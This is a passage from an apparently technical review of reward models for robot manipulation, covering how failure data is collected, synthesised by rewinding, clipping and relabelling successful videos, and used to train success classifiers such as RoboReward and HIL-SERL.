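Adding up the frame scores is also a problem because it rewards early progress as well as the final result. Suppose two attempts have 30 frames each. One advances steadily and finishes the task on the last frame, so a perfect progress model gives it a total of 15.5. The other gets 70% of the way in 10 frames and then stalls, for a total of 17.85. The failed attempt gets the higher total even though every frame is scored correctly. Some of the measured disagreement may therefore come from the summing.

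The human scores reflect the most progress a robot makes at any point in an attempt, so a robot that puts a cup in place and then knocks it over could keep its full score. In 11% of RoboArena's paired comparisons, the evaluator's stated preference did not match the scores. In one case, both attempts earned the same score, but the evaluator preferred the robot that succeeded on its first try. Tian and colleagues ranked attempts by these scores, so their accuracy figures mainly measure agreement about progress and are a weaker measure of care or safety.

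### Evidence that the scores are too high

Ranking accuracy can't show that a reward model's scores are too high, because adding the same amount to every total leaves the order unchanged. The evidence that they are too high comes from the individual videos.

Tian and colleagues filmed the lid video on their own two-armed robot. Three models scored it highly even though the instruction ruled out hitting the bowl. GVL and ReWiND were the two models whose scores kept rising in the nut video. GVL prompted GPT-5 to give low scores to undesired actions and allowed a 0 for clear safety violations. But it also prompted GPT-5 to judge each shuffled frame independently, which probably makes a brief event such as a collision easier to miss.

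Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) later found similar evidence in *FailBench*. They tested 13 models on 2,197 robot attempts from 14 public sources and read some of the written reasoning of Gemma-4-31B, one of the best. The reasoning often identified an uncertain detail, but the model still answered "success". In one video, the robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl. The bowl stayed empty, but the model's reasoning described the apple as clearly visible inside it. This informal reading covered a small share of the errors, so it can't show how common such errors are either.

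### Putting failures in the prompt

In their second experiment, Tian and colleagues added examples of failure to GVL's prompt in three steps. First they added a short list of common mistakes for each task, such as grasping the right object but failing to release it. A language model compiled the list from the evaluators' written comments. Next they added frames from real videos of those mistakes, and finally a score for every moment of a failed attempt.

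Text alone made little or no difference. Text with video raised accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks such as picking and pushing, where a failure is usually easy to see, but did not help with tool use. Adding the moment-by-moment scores raised accuracy by about 10% on pouring and tool use. When a robot dropped a wiper in one video, GVL's score fell sharply only if the prompt included a scored example.

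These gains are the paper's most direct support for collecting failures, but it's unclear how much of them comes from better recognition of failure. Some may come from overlap between the examples and the test set. Tian and colleagues removed the attempt that supplied Robo-Dopamine's goal picture from the test set. They don't describe doing the same for GVL's failure examples, and the scored examples came from pairs of attempts at the test tasks.

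An example left in the test appears in $2/n$ of the pairs for a task with $n$ attempts, which is every pair when there are two attempts and half of them when there are four. Suppose GVL starts at 60% accuracy on tasks with four attempts and learns from the example only to rank that one attempt lower. If its accuracy on the pairs that include the example rises to 80%, its overall accuracy rises to 70%, although it ranks the other attempts no better than before. This 10-point gain is as large as the one reported for the hardest tasks.

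However, the possible overlap makes the result for text more convincing, because the comments described attempts at the tasks in the test and still didn't help.

The experiment also didn't test successful examples in place of the failures, and successful examples can improve GVL too. When Ma and colleagues used GVL to detect success in simulated two-handed tasks, adding one successful demonstration to the prompt raised the share of its success labels that were correct from 71% to 85%. Any scored example, whether a success or a failure, shows the model what the robot looks like and how to use the scale. Without that test, we can't tell how much of the 8% or 10% came from seeing failures.

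The scores in the examples also call for some caution, because GVL generated them, not a person. GVL scored each pair of attempts ten times, and human preferences were used to select a set of scores that put the two attempts in the right order. A model guessing at random would produce at least one such set 99.9% of the time. The selection also checks only which attempt has the higher total, not whether the score falls when the robot makes its mistake.

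Finally, the experiment covered one model and involved no training. An example in a prompt helps with the task at hand, but a trained reward model has to apply what it learned to new robots and new kinds of mistake, and it can fail to do so. Navasardyan and colleagues tested five models that other teams had fine-tuned to detect robot failures, and all five did worse than the models they started from. The test used balanced accuracy, which averages the share of successes and the share of failures that a model identifies correctly, so guessing scores 0.5. RoboReward's 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.62, compared with 0.68 for its starting model.

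Guardian, another of the five, scored higher than its starting model on the two datasets closest to its training data but lower on the other eleven (0.60 versus 0.64). A third, RoboFAC, labelled all 30 failures in one dataset correctly, but also labelled 28 of the 30 successes as failures. Training on failures can evidently teach a model patterns specific to one dataset, or teach it to label nearly everything a failure.

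### Have pretrained models already seen enough failures?

Tian and colleagues discuss four objections to their position. Two are that uncertainty estimates or formally specified rewards could substitute for failure data. The other two are alternative explanations for the errors.

One objection is that vision-language models have already seen many accidents and botched jobs on the web, so a shortage of failures can't be the problem. Tian and colleagues reply that such footage rarely involves robots and doesn't come with human judgments of how heavily to penalise each mistake. Their tests can't settle this, because GPT-5 was the only general-purpose model they used and far stronger ones now exist.

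In *FLORA*, Leng, Man and colleagues (2026) tested several of these, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It ranked whole attempts best, with a rank correlation of 0.82 on 567 attempts unlike those in the benchmark's training data. If there are no ties, it put about 91% of pairs in the right order. This result comes from a different benchmark, so it isn't directly comparable with GPT-5's results, but it suggests that better pretraining can fix much of the problem with ranking whole attempts.

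Leng and colleagues tested whether models could find the moment of failure in 40 recordings of two-armed robots. They had people label each half-second step as normal, suboptimal or failed. "Failed" meant a major failure, a dangerous or destructive event, or a mistake that made the task impossible to complete. GPT-6 Astra identified none of the failed steps, and no other general-purpose model identified more than 12%. The team's own reward model, trained on human labels of this kind, identified 53%.

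GPT-6 Astra was almost as good as the trained model at spotting abnormal steps. In one recording, both models described a falling component, but only the trained one called it a failure. GPT-6 Astra seems to have learned from pretraining to recognise the event but not to predict how severely these judges would rate it, which fits the reply from Tian and colleagues.

Model size doesn't explain the difference. Leng and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter model from the Qwen3.5 family, while a 397-billion-parameter model from the same family, without their training, found only 3% of the failed steps. But part of the trained model's advantage may come from learning one team's definition of failure, since the same team supplied both the training labels and the test. The trained model also labeled about 11% of normal steps as failures. If 50 of every 1,000 steps were failures and the rest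 were normal, it would correctly flag about 27 failures and wrongly flag about 105 normal steps.

### Do the cameras miss what matters?

Tian and colleagues argue that the other explanation, missing sensor data, can't account for the errors they found, because people judged the same behaviour without feeling any forces. They accept that the limitation is real. A camera may not show whether a grip is firm or a plug has clicked into place, and no number of failure videos would supply that information.

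That reply is weaker than it looks, because RoboArena's evaluators ran the robot themselves and could hear it and look at the scene from any angle, while the reward models had only the recordings. Those recordings may be poor. RoboArena uses the same robot and camera setup as DROID, and Ma and colleagues found that many of the DROID videos they inspected after GVL had scored them badly had camera angles that hid the arm or the objects. A fairer comparison would have people judge the attempts from the recordings alone.

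Some errors are clearly not caused by missing sensory input. In one attempt that Navasardyan and colleagues examined, the grapes appeared to be in the gripper in one camera view, but the other two views showed them still on the table. The model received all three views and output "success".

Cropping each video to the area that decides the outcome adds no information, but it raised the balanced accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Flash from 0.74 to 0.81 on 100 RoboArena attempts. Across all the datasets, the gain was smaller, from 0.77 to 0.80. The model had therefore failed to use at least some of the evidence in the uncropped videos.

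The objection is strongest for tasks that depend on contact. On recordings of precise assembly work, none of the 13 models scored above 0.60 in the main comparison, and cropping only raised Gemini from 0.57 to 0.59. Navasardyan and colleagues suggest that the models may lack knowledge of the particular assembly board or may be unable to track such small parts. The lack of touch data could also explain the low scores. Four of their 14 sources include force or sound recordings, but none of the models received them, so nobody yet knows how much they would help.

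## Collecting real failures

Robots fail often in ordinary laboratory work, so a team may already have failures to train on. Each source of natural failures covers different mistakes.

### Where natural failures come from

The most relevant failures come from the kind of policy the reward model will score. A team can save copies of a policy partway through training and record each copy's failed attempts. In *WorldGuide*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in simulation and also disturbed the controls and moved objects at random. The disturbances produced coarse mistakes, such as knocked-over objects, while the saved policies made subtler ones, such as letting go of an object slightly too early.

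Evaluation logs are another source of failures, because laboratories run policies many times to measure their performance. Laboratories seldom release the recordings, but *Rollout then Recycle* (Selvaraj, Uttini and Kuosmanen, 2026) released 3,118 attempts by seven policies at 12 tabletop tasks. About 73% of the attempts failed. All the policies for a task learned from the same 50 demonstrations, so the recordings show how different policies fail in the same scene. RoboArena's scored attempts are also a by-product of evaluation.

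Irrelevant details in such logs can predict the label. Selvaraj and colleagues cut successful recordings at the moment of completion but let failures run until the operator stopped them. A reward model could learn that a long video ending with a motionless arm is a failure, so they recommend clipping the videos or matching their lengths. In one task, attaching a cable to a clip, all 270 policy attempts failed and the only successes were the 50 human demonstrations. A model trained on that task alone could learn to tell a person's movements from a policy's and ignore the cable.

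People also fail when they steer robots remotely. *RoboMIND* (Wu, Hou et al., 2024) includes about 5,000 of these failures with their causes, alongside 107,000 successful trajectories. In one, the arm misses a slot in a rack and the plate slips out. In another, the gripper opens early and drops a carrot, presumably because the operator triggered it by accident.

Inspectors found these failures while checking whether recordings were good enough to imitate, a stricter test than whether the task succeeded. Their eight criteria include jerky movement, a second grasp after a missed one, and the gripper leaving the camera's view. *RoboMIND 2.0* (2025) uses twelve criteria. A robot that needs two grasps before pouring can still put every nut on the plate, so anyone using rejected recordings as negative examples should first check that the task itself failed.

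Data collected in deployment includes situations that don't arise in a laboratory. For *Asking for Help*, Gokmen, Ho and Khansari (2023) collected about 9,000 attempts at opening latched doors in more than 50 unmodified meeting rooms. Operators supervised every attempt. The failures included missed handles and collisions with the door frame.

However, deployment records may not show how an attempt would have ended. If a robot halts as its elbow nears a door frame, nobody learns whether the elbow would have hit the frame. The same is true when a human supervisor stops the robot. Gokmen and colleagues note that people sometimes stop a good attempt because the robot's movements look unfamiliar, and sometimes step in too late.

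Finally, people can stage failures, which lets them choose the mistakes. *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026) introduced BotFails, a dataset in which operators steered a robot through several kinds of anomaly in ten household and industrial tasks. The paper also tested recordings of a trained policy attempting to solder. The policy's failures were more realistic but covered fewer types, because the researchers could not control its behaviour.

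Public failure datasets are fairly new. *FINO-Net* (2020) described its recordings of failed pushes, pours and placements as the first public multi-sensor dataset of manipulation failures. Later collections are larger, but real failures remain scarce. *RoboFAC* (2025), for example, has 8,960 simulated failures and only 480 real ones.

| Dataset | Real failures | Successes released with them | Label on a failure |
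|---|---|---|---|
| DROID | about 16,000 | about 76,000 | Outcome |
| Wu and colleagues | about 5,000 | 107,000, including 30,000 simulated | Cause |
| *RoboFAC* | 480 | 122 real, 1,160 simulated | One of six types |
| Selvaraj and colleagues | 2,288 | 600 demonstrations, 830 policy attempts | Outcome |

When Wu and colleagues compared their dataset with earlier ones, they marked DROID as having no failure data, even though its failures are public.

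An outcome label also leaves out when the attempt went wrong, which a progress model needs to learn. The survey *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026) recommends that future datasets record what preceded the failure, when it began, what caused it and whether the robot recovered.

### Showing a robot what to avoid

*Ergodic imitation* (Kalinowska, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2021) tested whether negative demonstrations help a robot learn a task. The researchers reused data from an earlier study in which 24 novices, none of whom had been asked to fail, tried to balance a pole on a simulated cart. They used each person's best attempts from the last of three practice sets as positive examples, and failed attempts from the first set as negative ones.

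The method scores each state by adding the time that successful demonstrations spend there and subtracting the time that failed ones do. A controller then tries to spend its time in high-scoring states. With three successes and three failures per person, the controller kept the pole up longer than with successes alone. Some of that gain may come from the extra demonstrations, since the plotted example without failures used only three.

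In another experiment, a simulated arm had to wipe a table around an object after learning from five demonstrations, either all positive or three positive and two negative. In ten trials, the mixed set led to no collisions and a median success of 100%, while the all-positive set sometimes led to collisions.

Subtraction works well when the failure is being in the wrong place, such as too close to an object. It works less well for pouring, because a spill and a good pour begin with the same reach, grip and lift. Subtracting the whole spill would lower the score of those steps too.

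### Using the policy to find false positives

Staging a failure requires someone to think of it first. A policy trained on the reward model's score can find mistakes that nobody thought of, and a team can use them to improve the reward model:

1. Train a success classifier on examples of success and whatever failures are available.
2. Train the policy for a while to raise the classifier's score.
3. Ask a person to label the highest-scoring results.
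4. Add the false positives to the negative examples and the real successes to the positive ones.
5. Retrain the classifier and return to step 2.

*End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* used this loop on a real robot arm. At fixed intervals, it asked a person about the camera image with the highest predicted chance of success since the last question. It also tried asking about the images the classifier was least certain about, but this worked less well. Only images the classifier scores as successes can be false positives, and the policy seeks out those images.

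This saves labour. In the earlier example, the robot hides nuts under the plate in one of every 1,000 attempts. A person who labels 75 random attempts has a 7% chance of seeing the mistake, while a person who checks only the highest-scoring of 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance, the same as the optimiser.

An earlier method, VICE, did not require a person. It is the method in *SERL* that counts every state the policy visits as a negative example. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) introduced it and tested it on a simulated four-legged robot that had to reach a goal 3 metres away. The robot ended an average of 0.64 metres from the goal with VICE, compared with 2.71 metres with a classifier trained once on negatives from a random policy.

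VICE mislabels the policy's successes as failures. Suppose a plain classifier trains on equal numbers of success examples and policy results, and a fraction $q$ of the policy's results are successes that look just like the examples. The best possible classifier then gives a success the score

$$D = \frac{1}{1+q}.$$

A success scores 1 when the policy never succeeds, and its score falls to 0.5 when the policy always does. A failure that looks unlike every success example still scores 0, so successes rank above such failures, but the score no longer measures the probability of success.

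The *End-to-End* experiments compared a fixed classifier, VICE, human labels, and VICE combined with human labels. Each run started with 80 images of successful outcomes and took 1.5 to 4 hours of robot time. Runs with human labels used 25 to 75 labels. The table gives success rates over ten trials.

| Task | Fixed classifier | VICE | Human labels | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
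| Drape a cloth over a box | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Put a book on a shelf | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |

In the combined method, a "no" from a person has no effect because the image is already among the negatives. The human labels helped by supplying more confirmed successes. In these tasks, the classifier therefore needed a wider range of successes as well as a way to find false positives.

A classifier can also become too accurate too early in training. *Self-Improving Robots* (2023) points out that distinguishing a policy's early attempts from successes is much easier than learning to succeed. The classifier soon scores every attempt near zero, so the policy can't use the scores to tell which attempts were better. The *End-to-End* system made its scores less extreme by training the classifier on blends of two images, with their labels blended in the same proportions.

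### A practical recipe

*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes HIL-SERL, a simpler recipe for training robots, and used it on tasks such as inserting computer parts and assembling a shelf. For each task, an operator steers the robot and presses a button when the task is complete. Images recorded at those moments become positive examples, and the rest become negative ones. The operator typically collects about 200 positive and 1,000 negative images in around five minutes. The team then trains a small classifier on top of a pretrained image network, checks that it is more than 95% accurate on separate images, and adds examples of its false positives and false negatives if necessary. Reported accuracies ranged from 95% to 99%. *HACTS* (2025) used the same numbers of images to train a robot to close a bin.

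The thousand negatives include few real failures. HIL-SERL's 1,200 images amount to about ten short trajectories, so most of the negatives probably show an unfinished attempt. The classifier learns from them to recognise an empty slot, but a part resting crookedly in the slot is harder to classify, so each extra false positive matters more than a typical negative.

The accuracy target can also be misleading, because a classifier that always answers "not done" would be 83% accurate on 200 positives and 1,000 negatives. Since the policy receives a score at every step, a 1% false-positive rate produces an average of one false success per 100-step failed attempt.

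HIL-SERL freezes the classifier before reinforcement learning begins, whereas *EvoHIL* (2026) keeps updating it. Images that a person confirms as successes become positive examples, while unconfirmed images become provisional negatives with less influence. The classifier's own "success" predictions never become positive examples. If they did, a spill that the classifier mistook for a success would train it to score other spills as successes. EvoHIL also limits how abruptly the reward can change during training.

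### Why hard negatives teach more

A failure that the model already scores correctly has little effect on training. If a classifier gives a failed attempt the probability $p$ of success, its cross-entropy loss is $-\log(1-p)$. Let $z$ be the number that the network converts into that probability. Then

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z} = p .$$

A failure scored 0.01 therefore pushes the score down with a force of 0.01, while one scored 0.95 pushes with a force of 0.95, so at that moment the second has 95 times as much effect on $z$. An arm that never leaves its starting position soon becomes an easy negative. A pour onto the wrong plate may remain a hard negative for much longer, because nearly every frame looks like success.

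Hard negatives are most useful when paired with a similar success. Liu and colleagues match segments of successful trajectories with failures at the same task that went wrong at about the same time. From these, they choose the failure whose images look most like the success. They also cut off the repeated grasping that often follows a failure, because it would otherwise dominate the training data.

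A team can also collect such pairs directly. In *Direct Experience World-Model Optimization*, Zhan, Chen and colleagues (2026) do so to improve policies that predict what will happen next. In simulation, they return to successive moments of a failed attempt and let the policy retry several times from each one. If some retries succeed from one moment but none from the next, something important probably happened between the two. The team keeps the shortest successful retry and the original failure as a matched pair.

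On a physical robot, a person chooses which moment in the recording to retry from and puts the objects and the arm back by hand, so the match is only approximate. A few retries also may not show whether the policy can recover. If it recovers 10% of the time, there is a 35% chance that ten retries all fail.

### How many failures, and which ones

These methods take anywhere from minutes to months of work. HIL-SERL uses about 1,000 negative images for one task in one place. Liu and colleagues used 300 expert trajectories and 60 failures in their experiments on real robots. Gokmen and colleagues used thousands of attempts at a single task, but in many rooms. These numbers don't show how few failures would have been enough.

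The number of distinct mistakes probably matters more than the total number of mistakes. If a mistake occurs in a fraction $f$ of attempts, a team needs about $3/f$ attempts for a 95% chance of recording it at least once, or 300 attempts for a mistake that occurs 1% of the time. The recordings from Selvaraj and colleagues average 25 seconds, so 300 attempts would take about two hours, plus the time to reset the scene.

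The balance between successes and failures in the training data affects what a score means. *DenseReward* (2026) used 1,500 successes and 1,486 failures from DROID. Suppose a classifier trained on an even split gives an attempt a 90% chance of success, or odds of 9 to 1. If only one attempt in ten succeeds where the robot works, the prior odds are 1 to 9 instead of 1 to 1, so the corrected odds are 1 to 1, or a 50% chance. This correction keeps the order of the scores, so it matters more for deciding when to stop a robot than for choosing the best of several attempts.

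Too many failures in the training data can make a reward model reject successes. Failures make up 88% of RoboFAC's trajectories, which may help explain why its model rejected nearly every success in one of the datasets Navasardyan and colleagues used.

Early policies fail often, so collecting failures from them takes fewer attempts. At the 73% failure rate in the data from Selvaraj and colleagues, 100 failures take about 137 attempts, compared with 2,000 for a policy that fails 5% of the time. Later failures are worth some of the extra attempts because they are more likely to resemble success. But early failures should stay in the data because a new policy trained from scratch will repeat them. McKinney and colleagues found that such policies did worse when the reward model's examples came mostly from a well-trained policy.

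Old outcome labels remain correct, because a spill is a failure whichever policy caused it, but old value labels can go out of date. Gokmen and colleagues trained their value model on attempts by more than 100 earlier policies. They treat its predictions as a lower bound for the current policy, assuming that each new policy is better than the last.

Using several robots and rooms makes it harder for the reward model to rely on the background, provided each place supplies both successes and failures. If all the spills come from one kitchen, the model can learn to associate that kitchen with failure. Selvaraj and colleagues recorded at three robot stations in one room, and camera faults affected some policies but not others, so a model may be able to tell from the images which policy was acting. They suggest holding out a whole policy or task to test whether the reward model can recognise new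 kinds of failure.

### What collection costs and what it misses

Collecting real failures takes labour and equipment as well as recording time. For Selvaraj and colleagues, one operator supervised, labelled and reset all 3,118 attempts, and some of the objects wore down. Gokmen and colleagues needed several months and a fleet of robots for their data collection. Their best model still missed 19% of the failures in more than 2,000 held-out attempts, and 14% of its alarms were false.

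Collecting more attempts does not guarantee more kinds of failure. *FailureGen* (2026) notes that a failure can depend on a particular combination of motion, object position and contact. A thousand attempts may include hundreds of missed grasps but never the combination that knocks a cup off the table. People also avoid or interrupt dangerous attempts.

Ordinary attempts also contain few of the most informative mistakes, so Liang, Lin and colleagues had to build special test sets for robots that make the right movement without the intended effect, put an object in the wrong place, or finish a step and then undo it. They also point out that a success classifier can reject only the kinds of failed ending that its negative examples cover, unless it can rely on the instruction.

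## Making failures out of successful trajectories

Successful demonstrations are plentiful, so many teams make negative examples by altering them. The alteration also determines most or all of the label, which avoids the slow work of judging a failed attempt moment by moment. The easiest methods edit the recording or its instruction. More demanding ones rerun the task with a deliberate mistake, either in a physics simulator or in a neural network that generates video.

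### Four negatives from one success

Suppose a ten-frame video shows a robot putting a pepper in a pot. The arm reaches for the pepper in frames 1 and 2, grips it in frame 3, lifts it in frames 4 and 5, carries it in frames 6 and 7, lowers it in frame 8, lets go in frame 9 and withdraws in frame 10.

| Negative | Frames shown | Instruction | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewound | 1 to 6, then 5, 4, 3, 2 | Put the pepper in the pot | Rises to 0.6, then falls to 0.2 |
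| Clipped | 1 to 6 | Put the pepper in the pot | 2 out of 5 |
| Relabelled, related task | 1 to 10 | Place the pepper in the shelf | 3 out of 5 |
| Relabelled, different task | 1 to 10 | Clean the pot on the stove | 1 out of 5 |

The two new instructions come from Lee and colleagues, who used clipping and relabelling to train RoboReward. The frame numbers are made up, and the grades are what their scoring rules would probably give. The rewound clip has a label for every frame because it is training data for a progress model, while RoboReward gives one grade for the whole video.

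### Playing the video backwards

Zhang, Luo and colleagues introduced rewinding in ReWiND. They choose a random frame $i$, play the video up to that point, add the previous $k$ frames in reverse order and discard the rest. For a demonstration of $T$ frames, the new clip and its labels are

$$o_1,\dots,o_i,\,o_{i-1},\dots,o_{i-k} \quad\text{and}\quad \tfrac{1}{T},\dots,\tfrac{i}{T},\,\tfrac{i-1}{T},\dots,\tfrac{i-k}{T}.$$

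If the cut comes just after the gripper closes on a cup, the clip looks roughly as if the robot grasped the cup and then lost its grip. Robometer also trains on rewound video.

Rewinding penalises a model that acts as a clock, scoring each frame only by its time in the clip. On the rewound pepper clip, such a model's scores keep rising to 1 while the labels fall to 0.2. Its squared errors on the last four frames add up to 1.20, and it has to use the pictures to reduce them.

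However, the labels add no information about any single frame. Frame 5 is labelled 0.5 both on the way forward and on the way back. A model that recognises each frame of the demonstration and returns its original label fits the rewound clips perfectly, but it could still give any score to a frame showing a pepper on the floor.

Rewinding did help with failures that came from policies rather than from editing. Zhang, Luo and colleagues collected failed, nearly successful and successful attempts from policies at various stages of training on 17 simulated tasks that the reward model had not seen. They then tested whether the model ranked the three groups correctly. The average rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect order, was 0.82 with rewinding and 0.56 without. If the only errors were swaps between neighbouring groups, the model would have made a swap on about 6 tasks with rewinding and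 about 15 without.

Other parts of the recipe mattered about as much. Without the extra wordings of each instruction, the correlation fell to 0.62, and without demonstrations from the test environment it fell to 0.18.

The reward model also worked in reinforcement learning on a real two-armed robot. About an hour of practice raised average success on five tasks from 12% to 68%. But a person watched each attempt and, when the robot succeeded, signalled success and ended the attempt, and the policy received a bonus. The reward model was therefore never used to determine whether the task was done, which is where a false positive would do the most harm.

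### Why a drop does not look like a reversed lift

As Liang, Lin and colleagues point out, a real drop happens forward in time. Suppose the robot takes two seconds to lift the pepper 20 centimetres. In reverse, the gripper lowers the pepper over two seconds, then opens and backs away, leaving the pepper where it started.

A dropped pepper falls 20 centimetres in about 0.2 seconds, or two frames of video at ten frames per second, while the empty gripper stays in the air. The pepper may bounce, roll under the pot or land on the floor, and no frame of the demonstration shows any of this. In a rewound clip, the hand and the pepper descend together. A model trained on such clips may therefore learn to lower the score when it sees that motion, which doesn't happen in a drop.

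The label can also be wrong for a drop. The earlier progress score suits a rewound clip because the clip returns to an earlier state. But if the pepper rolls onto the floor, the robot may be unable to reach it, which leaves the attempt worse off than at the start. The mismatch with a real failure is clearer in pouring, where the reversed video shows nuts leaping from the plate into the cup. Zhang, Luo and colleagues acknowledge that some rewound clips are physically impossible, but argue that this shouldn't affect training because the policy will never produce them. That is a good reason to think such clips do little harm, but they don't help the model recognise a spill.

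Reversal is more realistic for slow movements that don't depend on gravity. A drawer opening in reverse looks much like a drawer sliding shut, and a robot pushing a box in reverse looks much like the robot pushing it back.

### Repeating and reversing parts of a video

A ReWiND clip ends during the setback, but real attempts also include pauses, second tries and recoveries. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *World Value Models for Robotic Manipulation*, trained on videos with more varied edits. According to Liang, Lin and colleagues, the method splits a demonstration into chunks and keeps, repeats or reverses the frames in each. A repeated chunk resembles hesitation, and a reversed one resembles lost progress. The model can learn from these that a score may stay level or fall before the task is done. But the frames still come from successful attempts, so this method, like rewinding, doesn't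 show the model spills or drops.

Wang and colleagues also built a test from 800 suboptimal attempts by several types of robot, which people labeled for progress. Their model did better on it than the other models they tested. But they had also replaced the usual vision-language model with a world model, a network trained to predict how a scene will change, so the result doesn't show how much the edited chunks contributed.

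Human-labelled attempts are a better test of these methods than more reversed video. *RoboValue* (2026), for example, includes a measure that plays an attempt forwards and then backwards and checks whether the scores rise and then fall. Training on rewound clips prepares a model for exactly this task, so a high score wouldn't show that the model can recognise a failure such as a dropped cup.

### How RoboReward makes its negatives

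Lee and colleagues wanted a reward model that could grade whole attempts by several types of robot. They used up to 1,200 episodes, all successful, from each Open X-Embodiment dataset they chose, and made negative examples in two ways.

Clipping ends a successful video at an early, middle or late point and keeps the instruction. This teaches the model not to treat a good start as a finished task. Even a model trained on robot data can make that mistake. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model for robotics, gave full marks to an attempt in which the robot was supposed to put a toy monkey on a towel but was still holding it above the towel.

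A clipped video shows a robot doing the task correctly but stopping too soon. A failed policy may instead go through the whole motion and withdraw the arm, leaving the pot empty. If most clips end while the arm is still moving, the model can learn to treat a moving arm as the sign of failure.

Relabelling keeps the video and changes the instruction. Lee and colleagues compare it to hindsight experience replay, a technique that turns a failed attempt into a success by changing the goal to whatever the robot achieved. They do the reverse, in five steps:

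1. A small language model, Qwen3-4B, corrects the spelling and grammar of the original instruction.
2. GPT-5 mini looks at one frame per second and describes the scene, the robot's actions and the final state.
3. GPT-5 mini plans a different way of falling short for each grade from 1 to 4.
4. Qwen3-4B writes one new instruction per grade, using only objects visible in the video. The starting scene must not already satisfy it.
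5. GPT-5 mini checks the set and rejects it if the grades are inconsistent, in which case the process starts again.

The grades depend on the final state:

| Grade | Final state |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing relevant to the instruction has changed |
| 2 | There is a small change towards the goal |
| 3 | There is good progress, but a major requirement or several requirements are unmet |
| 4 | The result is right except for one minor requirement |
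| 5 | Every requirement is met |

Putting the pepper in the pot when the instruction says "shelf" gets the main spatial relation wrong, so the likely grade is 3. If the pepper is in the pot but the gripper hasn't let go, a 4 fits the rules better.

Relabelling penalises the model for ignoring the instruction. The full pepper video appears under three instructions, with grades of 5, 3 and 1. A model that uses only the video has to give all three the same grade, so its average error is at least 1.33 grades.

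Real failures usually differ from successes in the scene, not in the instruction. In an example from Liang, Lin and colleagues, a robot puts an object in the wrong place, so the instruction stays the same but one spatial relation in the picture changes. In robot tests by Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, relabelling also didn't stop RoboReward from rewarding the wrong object.

Grading only the final state also makes the grades a weak measure of safety. A robot that hits the pot on the way can still earn a 5 if it leaves no visible mark.

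### What RoboReward achieved

The training set has 45,072 examples, each pairing a video with a grade. Of these, 7,337 are human-scored attempts from RoboArena. The other 37,735, or 84%, are Open X-Embodiment successes and the negatives made from them. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned two vision-language models on this set, one with 4 billion parameters and one with 8 billion.

They tested the models on 2,831 videos whose original task descriptions did not appear in training, and measured mean absolute error, the average distance between the predicted and correct grades. The larger model's error was 0.665, down from 0.892 before fine-tuning. GPT-5 mini came second with 0.691, while GPT-5's error was 0.811. GPT-5 mini may have had an advantage because it helped write and check the synthetic examples, but it also beat GPT-5 by a wide margin on RoboArena, where people assigned the grades.

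One person checked each test grade and discarded the example if the grade was wrong. The checker also saw GPT-5 mini's explanation of the grade, which may have made the model's mistakes harder to notice.

Lee and colleagues then used the larger model for reinforcement learning on a real robot arm. Each training run lasted 6,000 steps, with at most 70 steps per attempt. The table gives success rates over 20 trials.

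| Source of the reward | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

RoboReward was clearly useful as a training signal, since neither setting was in its training data. But the experiment doesn't show how much the synthetic negatives contributed, because no robot learned from the scores of a version trained without them.

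### How much of the gain carries over to natural failures

Lee and colleagues used the smaller model to test how much the negatives contribute to grading accuracy. They removed first the clipped videos and then all the synthetic negatives, and kept the RoboArena data both times. The overall error gives equal weight to 23 groups of test videos. RoboArena is one of these groups, so it has only about 4% of the weight even though it supplies 35% of the videos. The last column gives the average for the other 22 groups. Its bottom two entries are calculated from the figures that Lee and colleagues report.

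| Training data | Overall error | RoboArena | Other 22 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 1.032 | 0.929 | 1.036 |
| All data | 0.845 | 0.806 | 0.847 |
| No clipped videos | 1.075 | 0.813 | 1.09 |
| No synthetic negatives | 1.450 | 0.797 | 1.48 |

The synthetic negatives made no useful difference on RoboArena, the only group with natural failures, where the error was 0.806 with them and 0.797 without. All of the improvement came from the other 22 groups. Every original video in those groups was a success, so the same clipping and relabelling process had produced all their failures.

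Much of the improvement also only reverses the harm done by training without synthetic negatives, which raised the error on the other groups from 1.036 to 1.48. The Open X-Embodiment data then contained only successes, so the model could predict 5 whenever a video didn't look like RoboArena. Adding the negatives reduced the error by about 0.63, but about 70% of that reduction only brought the model back to its starting level. The remaining 0.19 is the gain over not training at all.

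Lee and colleagues attribute the pattern to coverage. RoboArena uses one type of robot, so its failures don't prepare a model for the others, while the synthetic negatives cover many robots and scenes. This explanation is plausible, and if it is right, the remaining gain is useful. But the model may also have learned to recognize signs of how the synthetic negatives were made. A clipped video often stops mid-movement, and an instruction written to earn a 3 may contain an unusual extra condition. The test contains the same clues. Human checking doesn't remove them, because the checker confirmed that each grade was correct without confirming that a robot would fail in that way.

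The results can't separate these explanations, so they don't show how much of the 0.19 would remain on natural failures. Training a model on the synthetic negatives but not on RoboArena, then testing it on RoboArena, would help answer this. It would also reflect the situation of a team that has no natural failures. The existing comparison shows only that synthetic negatives add little when the training data already includes thousands of natural attempts from the same source. A simpler check would be to hide the video and see how well a model can predict the grade from the instruction alone.

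Other teams' tests of RoboReward had mixed results. On the real attempts collected by Navasardyan and colleagues, the larger RoboReward model was worse than its starting model at telling success from failure. Liang, Lin and colleagues found that it was good at filtering finished attempts by real robots, but worse than every other model they tested at detecting lost progress. That weakness isn't surprising, because RoboReward never learned to score the moments within an attempt.

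### Causing failures in simulation

A simulator can produce the events that editing leaves out. If a simulated gripper drops a pepper, the pepper falls and the gripper stays where it is. The simulator also records the position of every object, so a program can label the failure.

*DenseReward* describes such a process in detail. A motion planner carries out a task in five phases: reach, grasp, lift, move and place. The program then interferes with a chosen phase:

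| Outcome | How the program causes it | How the progress label changes |
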